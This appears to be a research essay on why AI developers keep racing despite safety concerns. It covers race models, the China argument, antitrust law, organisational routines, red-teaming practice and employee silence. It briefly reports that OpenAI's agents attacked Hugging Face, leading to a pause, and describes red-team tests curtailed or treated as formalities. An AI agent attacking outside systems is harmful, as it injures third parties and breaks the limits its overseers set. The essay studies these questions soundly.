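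Surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand relative to their rivals, and in the first row that knowledge doubles the risk. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its safety margin. AI companies are probably closer to the last column than the first, since anyone can compare the models they sell, though they can hide unreleased ones.

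The percentages are not forecasts for AI. Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams and no uncertainty about how safe a project is. Two other assumptions matter at least as much. The race ends at a single finish line, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can learn from a rival's accident. Safety work also only slows a team down, whereas some alignment research makes an AI model more useful to customers. Both assumptions would tend to make the race model too pessimistic. It may be too optimistic in assuming that all teams agree about how dangerous a given level of safety is, since real companies disagree about this.

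### The argument about China

The US government applies the same reasoning to countries. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

The strongest form of the argument is that a law or agreement in the United States binds only American companies. If Chinese developers carry on, the dangerous system still gets built, and an authoritarian government controls it. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with American ones, so a long American pause could give China the lead. Amodei accepts much of this, and his plan for slower progress keeps the controls on chip exports to China.

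Bessent's second remark is also very close to full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, this attitude increases the danger because it leads teams to take fewer precautions. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be terrible may be right, but should expect both countries to take more risks if each sees the other's lead this way.

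The claim that China will not pause is a forecast, and American policy can affect whether it comes true. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which was suspicious of Amodei's plan and noted that a global safety framework excluding China "is not quite global". A plan that invites China to cooperate while trying to widen the American lead gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt the invitation. Still, some cooperation has proved possible. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, though a hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

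The argument also does not rule out every slowdown. A country that is ahead can give up part of its lead by slowing down without being overtaken. Amodei's proposal includes a slowdown of this kind. The time this gains depends on the size of the lead, and Lifland thinks it would not be enough to make AI safe.

### Verification and investors

If a company would lose too much by slowing alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow together. Clark and Favaro thought this would take several well-funded developers in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions and all able to check on one another. Checking is hard. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," they wrote, in a passage that Quartz quotes. The computers that train a model can also serve customers, so the existence of a data centre reveals little about whether training is under way. Clark and Favaro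 also thought companies would have an enormous incentive to cheat secretly, since any company that continued while the others paused could take the lead.

Amodei's answer to this problem is the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see a hidden training run that a satellite would miss, if the company gives them full access. But evaluators at American companies would learn nothing about Chinese ones.

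The finding about information does not necessarily count against this kind of openness, because the teams in that model cannot make agreements, so knowing more about their rivals only helps them to race. Armstrong and colleagues note that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust those agreements need. Evaluators could reduce the problem by confirming that a company has kept its promises without revealing how capable its newest model is.

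Companies also have investors to satisfy. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May 2026, and in June it filed to sell shares in the same week that it called for a brake. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development, according to Outlook India. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a general slowdown could also hurt many people who own shares through a pension fund. This gives politicians a reason to hesitate too. A lot of money depends on continued progress, but these sums don't show how investors would treat a company that delayed a model for good reasons.

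### Antitrust law

Even companies that trusted one another might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing laws that protect joint research would cover only part of such a deal.

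Whether an agreement between competitors is legal depends largely on which test a court applies. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An article in Lawfare suggests that the government could announce that it will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere risk of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating, even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

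In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Six days later, on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to a slowdown when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They argue that a slower pace makes the subscriptions worth less.

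The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, in which staff described the pressure not to slow down alone, as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They object that the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The suit is only an allegation, and public statements of support fall short of a binding deal. But it puts the companies in an awkward position, because it leaves them free to slow down only individually, which they say competition prevents.

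Officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since both could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern.

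Most of these reassurances cover discussions of safety, not agreements on the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes this point about a 2014 policy statement that Woodward had alluded to as a precedent. In that statement, the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but they did not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

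In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on this kind of agreement. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One said industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Others doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan.

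One respondent doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected that defence. An agreement to slow AI for the sake of safety looks similar, so guidance might not protect it from private lawsuits.

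Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, since companies would not have to agree on a speed limit that the law imposed on all of them. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation for this kind of reason, and Amodei proposed speed limits as part of a federal law in November. President Trump, however, called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

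### How far stopping is a choice

Critics reply that the companies helped to create the race they say they cannot leave. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Companies have some influence over that regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against the positions they take in public, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Anthropic retreated from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, according to a Bloomberg report that Quartz describes. The company blamed a political climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

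OpenAI's pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July shows that a company can stop for a while. According to Holland & Knight, the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI stayed in business and still released Astra on 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the attack.

Defenders of the competitive explanation can answer that a pause of a few weeks is a poor guide to one that lasts until researchers solve alignment. OpenAI had a specific failure to investigate and could expect to resume. A company that stopped because of a general danger would have no date for resuming, and its staff and customers would know that. If it ended the pause after three months with little progress, people might take its next warning less seriously.

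This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a company could pause alone without losing much. It is weaker against the suggestion that a pause could change what others do. In the two-firm example, the rival's choice is fixed, but a leading company that gave up billions of dollars might convince a sceptical government that the danger is real, or reassure a worried rival that it could safely slow down too. Competitors could also just take its customers. No leading company has tried a long pause, so both sides are guessing about how others would respond.

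The explanation also fits some companies better than others. A company in third place may have no room to slow down, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. Karpf complains that Anthropic was winning when it asked for help in slowing down. It could have slowed somewhat without losing first place. How much it could have slowed depends on how close OpenAI was, which is hard for outsiders to judge because both companies have unreleased models.

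## The view that routines and safety procedures run independently of belief

A company with a comfortable lead may still not slow down, because continuing rarely requires anyone to make a decision. Its staff arrive to find a training run under way, a release date that several teams have planned around, and a list of tests to finish before then. Each of them can do their part without thinking the project as a whole is wise. On this view, changing what the staff believe makes little difference, because the same routines would run anyway.

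The view also applies to safety work. People can run a safety test they consider useless, and a company can keep running it after everyone who designed it has left.

### How a practice outlasts belief in it

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the classic account of routines, that an organisation remembers how to do things mainly by doing them. In an AI company, for example, one engineer might know which machines tend to fail during a long training run, and another might know which test results need a second look. Each knows whom to tell, but nobody knows the whole procedure or has written all of it down. Anyone who proposes a different procedure is therefore asking colleagues to replace something that already works with an idea, and even those who agree about the danger may prefer the old way.

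Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. Suppose a safety team wants six weeks to test each model, the product team wants one, and they settle on two. Neither team thinks two weeks is right, but both keep to it because asking for a third week would reopen the dispute, including old arguments about budgets and authority. If a researcher later finds that two weeks is too short to detect a new danger, colleagues may believe the finding but still not want to reopen the dispute.

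In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman traced inertia to outside pressure, arguing that customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To be reliable, they argued, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure day after day, which makes its core (its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and the market it serves) hard to change. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the theory as a causal chain in which standardised routines make a structure reproducible, reproducibility increases inertia, and inertia makes attempts to change the core rarer. Attempts that do happen raise the chance that the organisation fails. Age and size add to the inertia.

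Rigid firms can come to outnumber flexible ones even if nobody prefers rigidity. Suppose there are 100 firms, half of them rigid and half flexible. Frequent reorganising disrupts the flexible firms' work, and 15% of them fail each year, compared with 5% of the rigid firms. After ten years about 30 rigid firms and 10 flexible ones are left, so three quarters of the survivors are rigid, even though no firm has switched from one type to the other.

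Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a general version of this result as a theorem. In a closed population of organisations, which no new firms enter, the median level of inertia rises over time, and selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are intricate and opaque. AI companies are intricate, but they are not a closed population because people keep founding new ones.

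The firms that survive this process are reliable by the standards of the people who pay them. A practice can meet those standards and still be dangerous if the harm would come late or fall on someone else.

### Safety procedures as a source of legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers a reason other than reliability for a company to keep a safety procedure that achieves little. It argues that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because society considers them proper, and that having them brings trust and money whether or not they work. When safety and pollution became public issues, for example, organisations added safety and environmental programmes.

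Such programmes often fit daily work badly. A general rule may make no sense in a particular case, and rules from different sources can contradict each other. A manager who checked closely whether everyone followed the rules would only produce a public record of failures. So managers tend to keep the programme separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, collect little information about results and turn inspections into a ceremony.

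In their account, a decoupled organisation depends on people assuming that everyone else is doing their job in good faith, so its members need not be cynical. Someone who cares deeply about safety can work there contentedly, because they take the existence of the safety programme as a sign that colleagues are dealing with it.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge the results, as in schools and research units. Car makers could do this less, because customers and governments can inspect a car. An AI company partly resembles both. Customers can tell within days whether a new model writes better software, but nobody can easily tell whether it has become less likely to cause a catastrophe. If the theory is right, managers will control capabilities work closely and safety work loosely, even if they care about both.

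In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) and later work, the Swedish management scholar Nils Brunsson argued that organisations unable to meet all the demands on them can satisfy some people with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action. He thought that talking about a change could make it less likely, because critics who hear the right words or see the right decision stop pressing for more.

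Brunsson's mechanism fits a chief executive who calls for caution while the company trains its next model. But it would fit almost any promise that a company has not yet kept, so it is hard to refute. Public statements can also push a company to act, because employees and journalists can hold it to what it said. The mechanism is more plausible where a promise has no date and no outsider can check it.

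### Policy–practice and means–ends decoupling

Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with policies that people do not carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They argue that means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy that has little connection with its goal, has become more common and matters more.

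In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz found that they had only partly kept the promise by December. This may be a case of policy–practice decoupling, a gap between what an organisation says it will do and what it does. Three months is too short to call the gap lasting, and such gaps can gradually close, as one did in a government agency.

Red teaming offers an example of means–ends decoupling. Red teamers try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix weaknesses before release. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or worked closely with it. One was an outside expert who tested a government-developed chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. A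 tester could complete this task perfectly and still miss every danger not on the list.

The two gaps need different remedies. An auditor can find policy–practice decoupling by comparing the company's records with its policy. Finding means–ends decoupling requires knowing whether the test measures the danger, and researchers often do not know this for the most serious AI risks. Closer auditing may widen this second gap if it leads staff to choose tests that are easy to document. Bromley and Powell list similar side effects of monitoring work whose results are hard to judge: organisations become more complex, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their main goals.

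### A critic in charge of recalls at Ford

In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (1992) gives a rare first-hand account of how a job can override its holder's convictions, based on his own part in a scandal at Ford. As a business student, he had protested against the Vietnam War and railed in class against the conduct of companies. When he joined Ford in 1972, he told surprised friends that he could change business more from the inside. A year later he became Ford's recall coordinator, tracking reports of defects and making the first recommendation on whether to recall a car.

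One of these cars was the Pinto, a small model that Ford introduced in 1970 after about 25 months of development, against an industry average of 43. Ford wanted it to cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. Because of the hurry, Ford was already making the production tools when crash tests showed that the fuel tank often ruptured when the car was hit from behind at 31 miles an hour. Eight of 11 test cars had dangerous ruptures, and the other three had modifications to protect the tank. One possible modification would have cost $11 a car, but Ford sold the Pinto without it.

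In a memo that later became public, Ford used a standard calculation to compare the cost of a fix, $137 million, with its benefit, $49.5 million. The benefit came from avoiding 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The federal road safety agency had approved this method and supplied the value of a life. The benefit would have equalled the cost if each life had been valued at about $690,000. The memo is weaker evidence about the Pinto than its fame suggests, because it covered 12.5 million cars and trucks with similar tanks, and Gioia took no part in the original design decision.

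When he took over the recall job, he inherited about 100 active recalls and, by his own account, had no time to think about cases that did not fit a pattern. He treated a report as a problem only if the fault was frequent or had a directly traceable cause. The few reports of Pintos "lighting up" met neither criterion. Ford's legal office also forbade staff to use the word "problem" publicly because it suggested that the company was at fault, so they said "condition" instead.

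Early on, Gioia sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left someone at risk. This worry soon faded, and he came to think that emotion would prevent him from making rational decisions. He was troubled by photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died, but filed the report without marking it as special. Then he saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot, felt revulsion, and soon afterwards put the case forward for review, although the file was thin. Everyone at the review, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall, a decision he called "a good business decision, even if people might be dying".

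At that point Gioia's department did not know about the crash tests. When it found out, it reconsidered and compared the Pinto with other small cars. The Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot", though not by a wide margin, and Gioia again voted against a recall.

The second vote is better evidence for the view that routines override belief. By then the department had much stronger reason to think that people would die, but its criterion was whether the Pinto was clearly worse than its competitors, and evidence that all small cars were dangerous could not meet it. Nothing in the account suggests that the criteria loosened over time, so this was not the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard.

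Gioia explained his conduct with the idea of a script, a mental template that people use to recognise a situation and know what to do in it. Scripts save time, but they usually leave out moral considerations. He doubted the assumption, made in most models of ethical decisions, that people notice a moral dilemma when they face one. His own script as recall coordinator covered frequency and cause, and he did not see the fires as a moral question.

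Gioia wrote this account from memory more than 15 years later, and other factors may have influenced his vote. During the oil crisis the Pinto was one of the few Ford cars that people wanted, though he did not remember this influencing him. For several years after he began teaching the case, he still believed he had voted correctly. Only later did he conclude that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. So his vote did match his belief at the time, and the job had changed what he believed. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, after press exposés, a huge jury award to a burn victim and a formal finding by the regulator that they were defective.

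### Safety work inside technology firms

Researchers have since interviewed people in technology companies whose jobs resemble Gioia's. They often complain that safety work begins after the important choices have been made. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming started only once developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw requires expensive rework. One red teamer recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of a test that they should let the defenders win. Another team discovered that it could switch off the sensors of a weather prediction system, and its leaders furiously ordered it to stop the attacks.

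The managers in these two cases understood what the testers might find and did not want them to find it, so they were not following a routine blindly. The routine set the timing, which made the finding so unwelcome.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found the same pressure in the United States. They interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Before one major launch, a scientist was told, "You have 3 months before we ship...It doesn't matter what you find". The interviewees could usually measure a problem, because measuring does not delay anyone, but they had much less say over fixing it. One who had helped build a fairness measure into the company's testing platform said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Product teams mostly agreed to changes that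 a lawyer required, that improved the product or that would end a public relations crisis.

The interviews predate most of today's AI products and regulation, so they are best read as history. More recent research suggests that the incentives remain. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 American product managers, who coordinate the teams that build a product, about their use of generative AI. One worried that everyone was releasing AI features that nobody tracked or audited, but said that promotions depended on releasing them. Another trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the bureaucracy had already approved a tool as responsible. This trust closely resembles the assumption of good faith that Meyer and Rowan described. Engineers in earlier studies had thought that product managers made the ethical decisions, while the product managers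 thought that their superiors did.

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, about half of them product managers and just over half in the United States. Of these, 47% said they took steps to protect data privacy, 25% audited AI tools and only 14% did red teaming or similar tests. The most common measures were those that one person could take alone with little effort.

Other results from the survey count against the idea that policies are only for show. After adjusting for firm size and industry, the odds that a respondent did red teaming were 14 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI. That does not make red teaming 14 times as likely. If 5% of people without a policy did it, an odds ratio of 14 would imply that about 42% of people with one did. This is still a large difference, and there would be none if policies were fully decoupled from practice.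 Commitment from leaders was also associated with greater use of every measure in the survey.

The survey cannot show that the policies caused the testing. Companies that care about safety may adopt both, and the same person reported on the policy and the practice. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees. But the association is a reason to doubt that written policies are generally unconnected to the work.

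Routines can also protect safety work. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed some people who had introduced voluntary ethics reviews and had to ask product teams to take part. With leaders' support, the reviews became compulsory, and product teams came to treat them as another step before release, like a privacy review. A product manager who does not care about ethics still has to complete the form. Such a review may become a formality, but it no longer depends on the enthusiasm of the person who started it.

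### Doubts about a single gap

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question the assumption in all this research that people first hold a principle and then fail to act on it. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. The interviewees worked for police forces, charities, companies and research institutes. Most were strongly committed to the cause, but they disagreed about what responsible conduct required. An investigator thought that people who exploit others have no right to privacy, whereas the developer of a chatbot for possible victims avoided collecting personal data because an abuser might find it.

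Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can disappear:

- People may not perceive it. Asked whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, one investigator could only reply, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry".
- They may perceive it and judge something else more important, as in a company where revenue came first.
- They may want to act but lack the money or authority, or pass the responsibility to whoever uses the system.
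- They may act, but the result does not last. Some tools fell out of use when staff left.

The first of these resembles Gioia's experience at Ford. In the last, a practice that people believed in disappeared because no routine supported it, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about routines. A screening tool for workers survived its developers' move to another institution less because of good intentions than because a partner organisation took it over and kept it running.

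The sample is small and has little to do with frontier AI, but it weakens the assumption that practice departs from principles only under commercial pressure, since some of these projects were not run for profit. It also suggests that "the gap" is too vague a diagnosis, because ethics training might help people who do not perceive a problem but not those who lack a budget.

### Which routines of AI companies are rigid

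Few of these findings come from people known to work at frontier AI companies. The American companies are anonymous, and the red teamers, several of whom were university researchers, worked in China. All four studies relied on interviews or surveys, and none observed people at work. Applying the results to Anthropic or OpenAI therefore takes some guesswork.

Structural inertia poorly explains the overall direction of the leading AI developers. According to the theory, old organisations are the slowest to change, but these companies are young. They have also changed things that Hannan and Freeman counted as part of the core. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and became a seller of mass-market products within a few years. It also paused some of its work after the attack on Hugging Face. Since the company can make changes like these, habit alone does not explain why it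 keeps training models.

Inertia could still explain narrower habits, such as keeping to a release date. A safety team with three months to finish its work finds the date hard to move because marketing, sales and engineering have all planned around it. Competition better explains why managers set the date so early in the first place. If habit were the main cause, a company would keep its schedule even after its rivals slowed down, and no one has yet been able to observe that.

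The measures companies use to judge staff are similar. A product manager whose promotion depends on shipping cannot change that rule and may see it as fixed, but the executives who wrote it could change it next quarter. If they keep it, the reason is more likely their priorities than inertia, unless they have never thought about its effect on safety.

Evaluation runs are the best candidate for a true routine. A company has good reason to give each new model the same tests as the last one, because otherwise it cannot compare them. The results go into reports that outsiders expect to see. As models change, the tests may stop detecting what matters, but dropping a test would end the comparison with earlier models and might make the company look as if it were hiding something. Staff can therefore go on running a test that none of them still trusts.

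Some organisations resist this. One tester told Ren and colleagues that his manager wanted imaginative new attacks because the manager assumed engineers had already fixed any weakness described online. That avoids repetition but may miss old attacks that still work. Another tester said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the same places as the developers.

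Automation may change how these routines persist. An automated test runs on every new model whether or not anyone believes in it or reads the result. It is also easier to replace than a habit shared by 50 people, since an engineer can rewrite it without retraining anyone. But if the new version would delay a release, the safety and product teams will have to negotiate the delay again.

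## The view that the worried lack power or stay silent

An engineer who distrusts a safety test can often rewrite it, but usually can't delay a release until the result is in. That takes a decision right, the recognised authority to start, stop or delay an activity, which only a few people in most companies have. The others could still stop the work by refusing together to do it. On this view, dangerous practices continue because most of the people who worry about them have no authority over them, and those who could refuse together are afraid to go first or don't know how many would join.

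### A risk that every employee would reject

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik argues that a company can take a risk that all of its employees oppose. He begins with a company that cares only about money. For this company the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, because either way it earns nothing more. It can choose an option that has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, or one that is certain to reduce its market share by 20%. If the company is worth 100 and its value is proportional to its market share, the first option leaves it with 90 on average and the second with 80, so it chooses the first.

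Its employees would presumably rather lose the market share. Kovarik lists several ways in which the company could gamble anyway.

The simplest mechanism is pay. People already work for a salary when they would rather stay at home, and for a large enough one they might help with a gamble they dislike. Kovarik doesn't rely on this mechanism, because he thinks taking such money is morally questionable and he wants to show that even a company of good people could behave badly. In reply, leogao wrote that quite a few people, especially senior ones, no longer work for financial gain but to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future. Kovarik counts this as another kind of bribe.

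A company can also hire selectively. It might favour people who think the risk is low, or people who are too shy to object and could go along with the gamble even though they oppose it.

His third mechanism is the threat of dismissal. Suppose a launch needs 20 engineers and the company can replace up to five of them without delay. An engineer who refuses alone loses the job, and the launch goes ahead. If six refuse at once, the company has to postpone it. Each engineer might be willing to lose the job to stop the launch, but not if it would go ahead anyway. Each therefore keeps working unless they expect at least five others to refuse, so all 20 can end up carrying out a launch they oppose.

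Finally, the company can divide information. If recognising the danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know one, nobody has enough evidence to worry. leogao doubted that this matters much at OpenAI, which he thought had seldom walled teams off from one another. But he added that teams in a large company don't talk unless someone makes the effort, and that even when they do, changing course often takes a lot of work from people higher up.

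Kovarik calls his list an "existence proof", meaning it shows that such a company is possible but not how common it is. He doesn't know which of the mechanisms matter most inside real AI companies, and he allows that their overall effect could even be to push companies towards responsible behaviour.

### How many others have to act first

The 20 engineers all needed the same number of allies. People usually differ in this, and Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that small differences can decide what a group does. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, and it depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. For example, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, because their jobs are less secure.

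He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

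In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* of the group has acted by one step, the share that has acted by the next is *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted.

Granovetter imagined newspapers describing his first crowd as a mob of radicals and his second as a group of solid citizens watching one troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what their group does. A quiet workforce at an AI company may therefore be nearly as worried as one that protests. This is another reason not to treat differences between companies in the share of staff who signed the July letter as differences in belief.

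Real people are less exact than this. In Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), thresholds only change the odds. If a person's threshold is *T*% of the group and *L*% have already acted, the chance that the person acts in the next round is

1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where a lower *m* means more randomness. With *m* at 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with a threshold of 2 who has seen one rioter has about a 45% chance of joining. The second crowd therefore has a good chance of getting past the gap that stopped it, and much of the unpredictability that Granovetter found disappears.

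They also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All its members are keen to act, but in Granovetter's version they wait forever because nobody will go first. If the model includes some randomness, someone soon does. However, if everyone's threshold is 50, each person has about a 0.005% chance of starting in any round, so a group of 100 will probably wait a long time.

So one missing person matters less than Granovetter's example suggests, but a general reluctance to go first still matters a great deal. Both versions also assume that people can see how many others have acted. An employee deciding whether to object can see which colleagues have already spoken, but not which would speak if somebody else did.

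### Why employees keep concerns to themselves

Management scholars call it organisational silence when withholding concerns becomes the norm across an organisation. Morrison and Milliken introduced the term in *Organizational silence* (2000), where they were more interested in why most employees stay quiet than in why one does.

Morrison and Milliken explain in *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter article for managers, that the silence often begins with top management. Managers dislike criticism, especially from subordinates, and some believe that employees care only about themselves, that management knows best, or that disagreement is a bad sign. They therefore ask for few opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees notice this, compare experiences, and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

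The shared belief that speaking up is dangerous can exaggerate the danger. If someone criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if the promotion went to a better candidate. Once the story spreads, even managers who want criticism may not get any, and they may take the silence as agreement.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and nearly a quarter said they were not. The rest could talk only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of them could raise a problem with a particular task but not one with the organisation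 as a whole. People most often said they stayed silent because they feared others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued.

The figure of 34 out of 40 is easy to overinterpret. The interviewees were part-time business students at one university who knew that the study was about speaking up, and one such occasion in a career is not many. Their most common examples concerned incompetent colleagues and bosses rather than threats to human life. Distinguishing concerns about a task from concerns about the organisation seems more useful. An AI researcher might readily report that a model failed a test but hesitate to ask whether the company should be building the model at all.

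### Misjudging what colleagues think

Silence also keeps worried members from learning how many others agree with them. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that most others do not. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a case at a public health charity in Denver in the mid-1990s. One outspoken board member wanted the charity to exchange drug users' needles illegally. The other board members were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but they sat through months of planning meetings without saying so. When the vice-president, Mary Seawell, finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," she said.

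Company directors can make the same mistake. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) reports a survey of outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many of the others shared their doubts about its strategy. They were then less likely to voice those doubts, and the board was less likely to change the strategy. The tendency to underestimate shared doubts was weaker on boards whose outside directors had similar backgrounds or were friends.

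The study is relevant because a board can replace a chief executive, so a lack of formal power doesn't explain its members' silence. However, the directors were judging whether a strategy would make money, and a survey of this kind can't establish that misjudging their colleagues caused their silence.

An experiment in Saudi Arabia provides better evidence about cause. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. About three quarters guessed too low, even though the average participant knew half of the men in the room.

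The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and a better-paid version of the same job outside the home. Before they chose, the company told a random group of them how many Saudi men approved.

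| Outcome | Not told the true level of support | Told the true level |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home (separate experiment) | 18% | 33% |

The increase in sign-ups came from the men who had underestimated the support. The other men behaved the same whether or not they heard the true number. The experiment was too small to show whether more of the wives ended up working. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey at King Saud University, largely replicated the underestimation among male and female students, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how mothers' work affects the family.

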